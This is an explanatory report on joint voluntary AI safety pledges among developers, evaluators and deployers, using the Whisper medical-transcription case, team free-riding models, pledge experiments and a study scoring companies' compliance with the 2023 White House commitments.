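# Joint AI safety pledges among developers, evaluators and deployers that share no budget

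## Who makes joint safety pledges, and what it means to share no budget

A joint AI safety pledge is a public promise about AI safety that several organisations make in one text, usually without legal force. Governments have brokered most of the prominent ones. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained promises from seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, to test their models before release, protect unreleased models from theft and report on their models' capabilities and limits. Companies joined further pledges in 2024, at the Munich Security Conference and at an AI summit in Seoul, and two more in the autumn of 2026, the White House Accord and the Paris Call.

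In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) discuss the advantages and drawbacks of voluntary promises. A company can try its own way of meeting a promise, and it can follow one approach in countries whose laws differ. But it faces no penalty for breaking the promise, and often nobody is responsible for checking.

Funding is a separate difficulty. Testing a model, securing it and writing up the results all take staff and computing time, but the signatories' pledge usually creates no common budget and leaves open who pays for what.

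### One model, three organisations

Three roles recur in these pledges. A developer trains an AI model. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. A deployer provides a model or its output to users. All three appear in Burke and Schellmann's (2024) Associated Press story about hospitals, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*.

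OpenAI trained Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Nabla, a software firm, trained Whisper further on medical language and built it into a tool that transcribes and summarises patients' visits. By October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, and Nabla estimated that it had handled 7 million visits. Academics who worked for neither company tested Whisper and found that it sometimes writes down things that nobody said.

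OpenAI had the most control over the model. It could train a better version for everyone, and a spokesperson said that it uses researchers' findings in its updates. But it could not observe medical consultations, and it had little control over copies already downloaded. Users downloaded one recent version more than 4.2 million times in one month. Beyond updating the model, OpenAI could only advise users. It warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but medical centres used it anyway.

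The academics had recordings to check the transcripts against. Two professors, Allison Koenecke at Cornell and Mona Sloane at the University of Virginia, examined thousands of short clips from TalkBank, a research archive, and judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning because they could lead a reader to misunderstand the speaker. In one transcript, Whisper made up a medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Testers like these can publish what they find, but they cannot repair the model, and they could not easily learn how it affected patients because medical visits are confidential. Their numbers also depend a good deal on the audio they test. One group of computer scientists counted 187 inventions in more than 13,000 clear clips, about one for every seventy, while a University of Michigan researcher found inventions in eight of every ten public meeting transcripts he inspected.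 A whole meeting presumably gives a model many more chances to make errors than a short clip does.

Deployers see the product in use. Abridge, another maker of note-taking software for hospitals, monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after it releases a model, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). Deployers also decide how people work with the model. Nabla required doctors to edit and approve each note, which is a safeguard if busy doctors read carefully. But it also erased the original audio, for "data safety reasons", so nobody at OpenAI, at a university or in the hospital could compare a note with the conversation. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

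Newer tools still need outside testing. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues gave five recorded primary care cases to 11 AI note-taking tools and 18 people, and raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The people did better on all five cases, according to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026). On a case of back pain, they scored 43.8 out of a possible 50 and the software scored 20.3. Hospitals could not use the study to choose between products, because the researchers left the vendors unnamed for what they called "contractual reasons". Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health, told reporters that no federal safeguard exists for vetting such software.

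One organisation can hold two roles. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, September 2026) reported how hospital leaders had reacted to a new link between OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a leading supplier of hospital records software. OpenAI is both developer and deployer there. Nabla did a little of a developer's work when it trained Whisper further. A firm that both hears the complaints and trains the model can act on them quickly, but combining the roles also removes a party that might have objected.

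Developers also test their own models, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that this can leave a company as both the creator and the main assessor of its technology. In this report, an evaluator must be an outside organisation, so in-house testing does not make a developer an evaluator.

### Joint pledges and joint targets

A joint pledge is a public promise that several organisations make in one text. A joint target is more demanding, because the organisations are together answerable for reaching a result. OpenAI, the academics and Nabla set no such target, but suppose they had promised that no more than one clinical note in ten thousand would contain an invented sentence. OpenAI would have had to improve Whisper, the academics to measure the error rate, and Nabla to keep the audio long enough for someone to check it. None of them could have met the target alone, and if any one had failed,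 all three would have missed it.

The AI pledges contain few targets like that. They consist mostly of promises that each signer makes about its own conduct, gathered in one text. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). President Trump described the arrangement differently, telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, he also said that AI firms should police themselves.

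The two descriptions imply different costs. A firm that polices itself needs its own staff and perhaps an auditor, while firms that policed each other would need access to their rivals' models and someone to pay for the inspections. The signers agreed to meet regularly about standards, but not to inspect one another. The Paris Call of November 2026 comes closer to treating safety as a shared task. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the Call's signers declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of the most capable models alone.

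Signers with different roles have often made the same promises. Wang and colleagues found that the 16 companies in the 2023 White House commitments accepted essentially one list, although some of them largely do not develop models. Those companies still promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. Organisations that mainly test other companies' models seldom sign pledges. They usually appear in them as groups that the signers promise to consult.

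### Who pays

Shared funding means either a common budget or a rule in the pledge for who pays for what. Signers can arrange funding in one of three ways, which the Whisper case helps to distinguish.

If each signer paid its own costs, OpenAI would pay for retraining, Nabla would pay for storing audio, and the academics would look for grants. Each would decide alone how much to spend. Alternatively, one signer could pay another under a separate contract. Nabla might hire the academics to test its tool, and the two would negotiate what the academics could see and publish, perhaps in a document that no outsider reads. With a common fund, all the signers would contribute agreed shares and the fund would hire the testers, so no single company could dismiss a tester whose results it disliked. The contributors would have to agree on the shares first, which is presumably one reason such funds are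 rare.

The people who actually tested Whisper got money from outside the chain of developers and deployers. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation, partly funded the academic study. A grant like that can pay for valuable work, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the next test.

Some support is in kind, meaning staff time, model access or computing credits rather than money. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, that allowed the institute to test their models directly. But an evaluator with no budget for staff can do very little with model access.

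The AI pledges mostly leave signers to pay their own costs or make separate contracts. Under the Seoul commitments, whose full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work, but judges for itself what is sufficient. It takes account of independent evaluators' results only "as appropriate". O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press observed at the time that the first White House commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology.

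Those 2023 commitments include one promise to pay outsiders, through bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in the companies' systems. This is close to a funding rule, but each company funds and runs its own scheme, and a prize for finding a flaw does not pay for months of systematic testing that may find nothing.

The White House Accord goes further on outside checks but is no clearer about money. Each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The signers named no auditors and set no technical standards for the audit, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Companies that must find their own auditors will most likely pay them too, which has its own problems. A later section discusses evaluators' income.

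A large developer that signs a joint pledge may spend heavily on safety without a shared budget. But outsiders cannot tell from the pledge whether the amount is adequate, and no signer can call on another to make up a shortfall.

### What it means to keep a pledge

People who ask whether companies kept a pledge may be asking whether the companies published what they promised, whether they did what they promised, or whether risk fell, and each question needs its own evidence.

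Publication is the easiest to establish. The Seoul signers promised to publish a safety framework, a developer's rules for measuring severe risks and deciding what to do about them, and anyone can look for the document and its date. A company can alter the document later, so it needs to be checked more than once. The signers also promised to tell the public, with reasons, when their approach changed, so an unannounced revision would itself break the pledge. *Silent Revision* (2026) gives a method for detecting such revisions. Its coders count a sentence as a commitment if the company is the grammatical subject and the verb expresses an intention or obligation ("will", "must", "aim", even "may") or describes a current practice. They then sort the commitments by subject, such as whether outsiders take part in testing or what a particular test result obliges the company to do. Comparing versions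 this way can show that a company has removed a promise, but not whether the company ever acted on it.

Conduct is harder to see from outside. Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each testing whether a company had done one specific thing it promised, and scored all 16 companies from the companies' own publications. A company scored one on an indicator if the researchers found sufficient public documentation and zero if they did not. Some companies may therefore have scored zero on promises they kept, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and firms have decent reasons to stay quiet about how they guard their model weights. Scores of one are also imperfect evidence because they rely on companies' accounts of themselves. Better evidence would come from internal records, staff testimony or an auditor who has access to both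 and can publish.

Good information about a company's conduct is not enough to hold it to its word. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses the political theorist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost judges that American regulation of medical devices meets all three, since the regulator can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation. He rates the voluntary commitments of AI developers as failing. He stresses that these are one analyst's ratings, but a much better one would be hard to justify while no body can require a signer to explain itself.

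A company can keep its promise without that proving that risk fell. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with steps to protect children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The effect of these partnerships on children's safety remains unclear.

To show that a pledge reduced risk, someone must measure the harm before and after it and roughly estimate what would have happened without it. This is feasible for a transcription tool, because testers can keep a sample of the audio and count the invented passages in each version's transcripts. For rare and severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, there is no series of past events to count, so evaluators test what a model can do and infer the risk from that.

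In both cases, it is hard to know what would have happened without the pledge. In the White House scores, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fit the promises better, not because it signed earlier.

### The pledges in order of date

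- July 2023 to July 2024: the White House voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple a year after the first group.
- February 2024: the AI Elections Accord, on deceptive AI content in elections. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 organisations, with developers such as OpenAI beside social media platforms such as TikTok and security firms such as McAfee.
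- 21 May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organisations accepted at the Seoul summit. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, between President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- 9 November 2026: the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed, along with four civil society organisations, among them SaferAI and LawZero, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026).

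## Why a joint target without shared money tends to be underfunded

Suppose OpenAI, Nabla and the academics who tested Whisper had promised to limit invented sentences to one clinical note in ten thousand. An extra week of work by any of them would have helped all three, but whoever did the work would have paid for all of it. Each would therefore have had a reason to free-ride, doing somewhat less and hoping the others did more.

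Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied free-riding among people who share the proceeds of joint work. In the model, everyone can see the team's result but not how much effort the others made. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, restates the model and fills gaps in Holmstrom's proof.

### Three parties and one result

Let a developer, an evaluator and a deployer each choose a level of effort, e, at a cost of e²/2. Under this formula the next small unit of effort always costs e, so work gets dearer the more a party has already done. The result, measured in money, is the sum of the three efforts, and each party receives a third of it. A developer that chooses e₁ therefore ends up with

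(e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3 − e₁²/2

As the developer raises e₁, its share of the result grows by 1/3 per unit and its costs grow by e₁ per unit. Extra effort therefore increases its net gain until e₁ reaches 1/3 and reduces it after that. Neither rate depends on the other parties' efforts, so the developer picks 1/3 whatever it expects of them. The evaluator and the deployer face the same calculation and also pick 1/3. The result is then 1, each party's effort costs 1/18, and the parties' combined net gain is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

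A unit of effort is worth a full unit to the group, though, so the group does best if each party continues until e reaches 1. The result would be 3 at a total cost of 1.5, leaving a joint gain of 1.5, or 0.5 for each party instead of 0.28.

A promise to choose 1 does not change these incentives. If the developer and the deployer keep the promise but the evaluator drops back to 1/3, the result is 7/3. The evaluator receives 0.78, spends 0.06 and keeps 0.72, which is more than the 0.5 it would have had by keeping the promise. The other two are left with 0.28 each, the same amount as they would have had with no promise.

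The shortfall grows with the number of parties. Each of n equal parties receives 1/n of what its effort adds, so it stops at an effort level of 1/n. With sixteen parties, each would stop at 1/16.

### Dividing the result differently

An unequal split does not solve the problem. A party chooses an effort of 1 only if it receives the full value that its last unit of effort adds, and three parties cannot all receive the full value. Holmstrom proved more generally that no rule that always shares out exactly the entire result can lead every party to choose the best level of effort, however complicated the rule is.

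The proof relies on the fact that nobody can tell who slacked. Suppose the result falls short by a small amount, say 0.01. Any of the three parties could have caused the shortfall, and at the best level of effort, slacking that much saved the party responsible about 0.01. To deter all three, the rule must take at least 0.01 from each, or 0.03 in total. But the team has only 0.01 less to share, so a rule that shares out everything must give the other 0.02 back to somebody.

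The problem disappears if the team can throw money away. Border gives a rule that does this: each party gets a fixed bonus if the result reaches the best level and nothing if it falls short. In the example, the bonus could be 0.9 each for a result of 3. A party that does its part spends 0.5 and keeps 0.4, while one that does less loses the bonus. But if each party expects the others to do nothing, its best choice is also to do nothing, because no one would spend 4.5 to reach 3 alone. And if the result fell just short, the three would want to split the withheld money among themselves, so someone outside the team has to hold it. Holmstrom assigned this role to the principal, in effect the firm's owner, and suggested that having a principal gives firms an advantage over partnerships in which the workers divide everything. The signers of a joint pledge resemble a partnership more than a firm.

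A common budget can also solve this problem if someone can check who did what. Suppose each party must pay a fixed 2/3 into a fund, which pays out 2/3 for every unit of work a party can document. Each party then gains 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 from a unit of effort, so it chooses an effort of 1, three times what it would choose without the fund. Each party also gets back exactly what it paid in.

### When the least effort sets the result

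*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two rules for cases where efforts do not add up. Under the weakest-link rule the result equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. Security often follows the weakest-link rule. If three companies hold copies of the same model weights, a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. The target for clinical notes would have worked in much the same way.

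In this example, the three parties and the cost, e²/2, are the same as before, but the result is the lowest of the three efforts and the benefits are unequal. The developer and the deployer each receive 0.45 of the result, because a safer product helps them sell. The evaluator, which has no product, receives 0.10.

The evaluator gains 0.10 from a unit of effort and stops at 0.1. The developer would go to 0.45, but any effort beyond 0.1 is wasted, so it also stops at 0.1, as does the deployer. Raising the result by a unit is worth 1 to the group and requires all three to work more, at a combined marginal cost of three times the current level. The best common level is therefore 1/3, which would give a joint gain of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 they get at 0.1.

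The evaluator will choose an effort level of 1/3 only if it gains 1/3 per unit of effort. It already gains 0.10, so it is 0.233 short. If the developer and the deployer each pay it half of the shortfall, about 0.117 per unit of effort, the evaluator chooses 1/3. After paying, they each still gain 0.45 − 0.117 = 0.333 per unit, so 1/3 is also the best level for them.

| Net gain | No payments, all choose 0.1 | Payments to the evaluator, all choose 1/3 |
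|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Deployer | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Evaluator | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Together | 0.085 | 0.167 |

The developer's net gain of 0.056 is its benefit of 0.150 minus the 0.056 it spends on its own work and the 0.039 it spends on the evaluator's. It is better off paying for the evaluator's work because its own work is worth little without it.

The payment must depend on the evaluator's effort. If the two companies paid the same money as a lump sum, the evaluator would still gain only 0.10 from each further unit of effort and would stop at 0.1. The payment must also be binding, because the developer can save 0.039 by not paying once the evaluator has done its work. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* makes this point about two countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts. If both can back out freely, the promises are "cheap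 talk" and emissions return to their original level.

This remedy shares out the whole result and still reaches the best level. That is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, which assumes that extra effort by any one party always raises the result. The assumption fails when the lowest effort determines the result, and a party that slacks then lowers the result for itself too, so it cannot free-ride on the others' work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argued that free-riding should be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule, and their experiments supported this. A weakest-link target is more likely to be held back by a party with too little money or too little at stake than by free-riding, and paying that party is a cheap way to help everyone.

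### How real pledges differ from the model

The numbers above depend on strong assumptions. Each party knows every cost and benefit, anyone can count units of effort, luck does not affect the results, the parties decide only once, and nobody outside the three parties benefits. If patients gain from accurate notes, the best level of effort is higher than either calculation suggests, and even a well-funded group acting in its own interest would do too little.

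In the first model, no party's choice depends on what the others do, but in reality a deployer may do less on safety when its supplier does more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model and the firms that build products on it. Each firm tops up the supplier's safety work to the level that suits the firm, and spends nothing if the supplier has already reached it. If a regulator audits the supplier and makes it invest more, the firms cut back. Total investment still differs from what would be best for the industry, which the paper describes as a collective-action problem.

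The shares can also be set by bargaining. In the model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a general-purpose producer invests first, a specialist then adapts the technology, and the two may bargain over how to divide the revenue. A small evaluator that bargains with a large developer may well end up with a share like the 0.10 above.

Parties also know things about themselves that their partners don't. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses the example of cycling, where each rider knows better than the team how strong he is that day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained of having to support an unwell leader while he himself was in form. Similarly, a developer could know that its next model needs more testing than usual without its partners knowing.

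Payment can also change what an evaluator reports. The model includes only how much the evaluator works, but a tester that depends on a developer's money might work hard and still soften its findings. Many signers of AI pledges also compete with one another. If a developer loses customers by delaying a release for testing, e²/2 does not capture that cost, and the developer may even profit from a rival's accident.

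### Blame when many contribute

Blame, like money, can make a party do its share, but it has a problem similar to that of Holmstrom's sharing rules. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. In government, so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. He thought the two usual answers, which hold either whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole responsible, distort the idea of responsibility. But people can make a different excuse under each of his two tests. In the hospitals, OpenAI could point to its warning and blame the harm on other people's choices, while a doctor who approved a faulty note could plead ignorance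 because the recording no longer existed.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that it is too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases, and they attribute that conclusion mostly to the method used to reach it. The Whisper case partly supports them, because OpenAI, Nabla and the hospitals can each answer for their own part, even if no one answers for the whole. But those parts can be separated only because reporters and academics found out who had done what. A joint pledge that does not assign the work leaves no such record, so after a failure every signer can say it thought the missing piece was another signer's job. A rule about who pays for what would also help here, because it would show who was supposed to do what.

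### Pledges in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas with students and small sums of money. For *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the standard game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. A student could keep a token or put it into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the student who gave it, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

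Students in groups that stayed together for ten rounds contributed 7.5 tokens on average, but only 3.2 in the last round. Fehr and Gächter then let players see what each of the others had given and pay to reduce the others' earnings. Punishing brought the punisher no money, so selfish players would not be expected to do it, but the students did, and they punished the lowest contributors most heavily. Contributions in the stable groups rose to 17 tokens on average and 18.2 in the last round, when more than four-fifths of the players gave everything they had. Punishment also raised average contributions from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens when the groups changed every round.

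This result depends on punished players being unable to retaliate. When Nikiforakis repeated the experiment and let players punish their punishers, contributions fell steadily towards zero, about as fast as with no punishment. Rival companies can retaliate in many ways, such as lobbying or poaching staff, so a developer may hesitate to accuse another of breaking a pledge.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested pledges in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They put 195 students into groups of five to imitate the Paris climate agreement, under which countries choose their own targets and others review them. Each student had five chips worth ten cents each and fifteen worth a euro each, and every chip given to the group paid all five members five cents. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss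 fell steadily, and it reached zero only if the group gave all 100.

Each expensive chip given above that threshold costs the giver €1. It cuts the chance of losing €20 by two percentage points, which is worth 40 cents to each player, and also pays each player five cents. This creates a dilemma because the benefit to the group totals €2.25, but the giver gets back only 45 cents.

Before anyone contributed, the group set a target, the median of the members' proposals, and each member pledged an amount. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, the players also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect earnings.

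When the grades came after the pledges or at the end, students proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the roughly 79 proposed without review, and higher targets led to higher pledges. But Barrett and Dannenberg found no significant increase in what the groups gave. The largest increase was in the version with grades at the end, where contributions were 19% higher than without review (p = 0.112, so chance could easily explain it). If real, that increase would be worthwhile, because it cut the average chance of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. In every version, the groups pledged less than their target and gave less than they pledged.

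People who pledged little gave little, but people who pledged a lot did not always give a lot. One or two free-riders were usually enough to make a group fail, because the others noticed after the first stage and gave less in the second. Only one of the eleven most successful groups included anyone who had given five chips or fewer at the start.

A pledge can also fail because it is too easy to keep. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, had 371 people in Singapore play in groups of three. Each chose how much to produce, and higher total production raised each player's risk of losing the round's earnings. The group would have done best if each player had produced 19.2 units. Players produced 23.5 on average without an agreement and 23.6 with voluntary pledges. 85% of players joined the agreements,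 and those who joined kept within their pledges about nine times in ten, but only a third of the pledges were lower than what the player had been producing before. When the researchers added a fine for every unit above the pledge, players kept their pledges even more often, but they could avoid the fine by committing to little or staying out, and average production was 24.0. Measuring only whether players kept their pledges would have made these agreements look successful.

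The subject of the negotiation seems to matter more than the review. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, studied groups of four whose members had unequal wealth and benefits. When each member chose its own commitment and the experimenters enforced it, investment reached 45% of the best level. When members instead proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who took part, investment reached 83%. Without enforcement, investment reached 34% with individual commitments and 52% with a common minimum.

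The rule worked because the lowest proposal set everyone's minimum commitment, so a member who raised it raised everyone's commitment and could not end up giving alone. When the researchers asked the groups to agree on a separate amount for each member, more than half failed. AI pledges that let each company decide what is sufficient look more like these individual commitments. But a single minimum is harder to write for AI safety than for money, because a hundred hours of testing at one company may be worth far less than at another.

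### Reputation, repeated dealings and the threat of law

This argument may be too pessimistic about companies, which care about their reputations and will deal with each other again. If the three-party model is repeated, a party that breaks its promise gains 0.22 in that round (0.72 instead of 0.5). If the others then stop cooperating for good, it loses 0.22 in every later round (0.28 instead of 0.5). Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile if the party values each round at least half as much as the one before. A company that plans to release models for years is likely to meet that condition. However, the others must be able to recognise a shortfall, which may be difficult in AI safety because a bad result may come from bad luck and negligence may go unnoticed for a long time. A company that expects one decisive race may also care little about later rounds.

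Fehr and Gächter's data show that repeated interaction can raise contributions temporarily. Without punishment, students in stable groups gave twice as much on average as students whose groups changed every round, but most of this difference had disappeared by the last round.

The laboratory evidence for the effect of reputation is weak. Poor grades barely affected the players in Magdeburg, and Del Ponte and colleagues found that players who lost reputation points did not produce less afterwards. In their review of earlier experiments, the effects of approval and disapproval ranged from mildly positive to none, and tended to fade. But a student loses nothing from a bad grade, while a company with a bad name can lose customers and staff. Reputation should matter more where buyers can tell careful suppliers from careless ones, which hospitals choosing a transcription tool mostly could not.

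Companies may also keep pledges to head off regulation. In the three-party model, if a result below 3 would bring a law that costs each party more than 0.22, no party would gain by slacking while the others keep their promises. The government would be doing what Holmstrom asked of an outsider, making all the parties lose more than the shortfall itself. None of the experiments above tested such a threat, and its effect depends on what the companies expect the law to require. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a required safety level no higher than the one firms would choose anyway changes nothing. Companies could also free-ride on each other's efforts to avoid a law, since a company that does little benefits from its absence as much as one that does a lot.

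The most hopeful evidence comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources without a central authority. Many such groups lasted for generations. Their members watched one another and punished offenders, usually lightly at first and more heavily for repeat offences. Schmidt and Ockenfels count her work among the field evidence that people cooperate when their commitments are reciprocal. Ostrom also ran experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner in which players shared a resource. Fehr and Gächter note that the same people played together throughout, did not know when the game would end, and could build reputations. The players punished one another based on past behaviour.

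The leading AI developers meet several of these conditions, since they are few, know each other and expect to keep dealing with each other with no fixed end. But they lack monitoring and penalties. A farmer on a shared canal can see when a neighbour takes too much water, but a developer cannot see how many people a rival has assigned to safety testing.

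## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises that the Biden administration had sought. The administration presented them as a stopgap, writing in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that making AI safe and useful "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

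### The eight promises

The companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, using both their own staff and independent experts
2. work toward sharing information about risks and dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments, and set up or join a forum for safety standards
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal employees
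4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses, either through a new bounty, contest or prize or by adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests
7. prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
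8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens understand the technology

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the commitments in September 2023. Apple joined on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). These companies do very different work. Stability AI trains image generators, Palantir sells data software to governments and businesses, and Scale AI's work includes testing other firms' models.

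The White House changed the text between the first two rounds. In July, any promise about particular models applied only to models more powerful than everything already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could have released one model after another without having promised to test any of them. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), these promises apply to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so each new flagship is covered. The White House also added that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI, but it did not say which promises went with which role.

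### Promises that depend on other people

A company can alone guard its weights, publish reports and watermark its images, but it needs other people for outside testing, information sharing and flaw reporting.

Outside testing takes experts who can judge, for instance, whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. The company has to give them access, and somebody has to pay them. The White House commitments contain no budget and no rule about payment, so each company presumably pays for its own testing.

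Sharing information takes at least two willing parties, and a company that tells rivals about a dangerous capability has no guarantee that they will do the same. The commitment to share information is also the most weakly worded, since the companies promised only to "work toward" it. For model weights, they promised to let only people whose jobs require it have access and to run a robust programme for detecting insider threats.

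A company can open a bounty programme alone, but the programme will reveal flaws only if outsiders report them. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Longpre and colleagues that AI companies' rules for outside researchers were unclear and uneven. Researchers who fear a lawsuit may not report flaws, however large the bounty.

### From a promise to a score

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published their study of the commitments in August 2025 and revised it that September. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each promise, with wording taken from the text of the commitments. With 16 companies, this made 480 company-indicator pairs.

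They used only evidence that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded news reports, leaks and outside analyses so that each company controlled its own score. They gathered model documentation, policies, research papers and blog posts, and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

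Two of the four researchers independently scored every pair, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs (75.6%), and all four settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, but it is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, since about half of the final scores were ones and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time.

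For example, the researchers turned the promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" into a criterion that the company must restrict access to the weights specifically, not just to data or code. They then looked for evidence from each company.

OpenAI scored one because it had described a service that controls employees' access to sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection scored zero because it had described restrictions only on data and code. Anthropic also scored zero. It had published a security standard that included tools for managing access, but had not specifically said that it limited access to weights.

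Google scored one for limiting access to staff with a business need. Cohere scored zero, although it had written that only employees who need cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their jobs can use them. The researchers reasoned that securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. But their summary of Google's evidence does not mention weights either, so the two companies look much alike on the reasons given.

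### The results

The companies together earned 256 of the 480 possible points, a mean of 53%. No company met all 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25 (83%), Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Apple came last with 4 (13%).

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other labels | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
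| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Companies averaged 17% on weight security, and 11 of them scored zero. Elsewhere the revised paper reports an average of 23%, with ten companies at zero, because Palantir gets full marks there by default as a firm that does not develop frontier models. The 17% figure better reflects what companies had documented. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one. Only Anthropic had described a programme for detecting insider threats.

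Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outside reports, which surprised the researchers because a bounty works better the more people know about it. But the 34% average understates how well companies kept this promise. They had promised to set up a new scheme or extend an old one, and the researchers scored these alternatives as two separate indicators. Google got half marks for extending its existing programme to cover generative AI. Inflection started a bounty but missed the other point because it had no older programme to extend. If either alternative is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise, and the overall mean rises only slightly, to about 55%.

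On the four information-sharing indicators, companies seem to have done most where the promise required the least of them. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group that works on standards. Nine received credit for sharing non-public information with other companies, and seven for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with the government.

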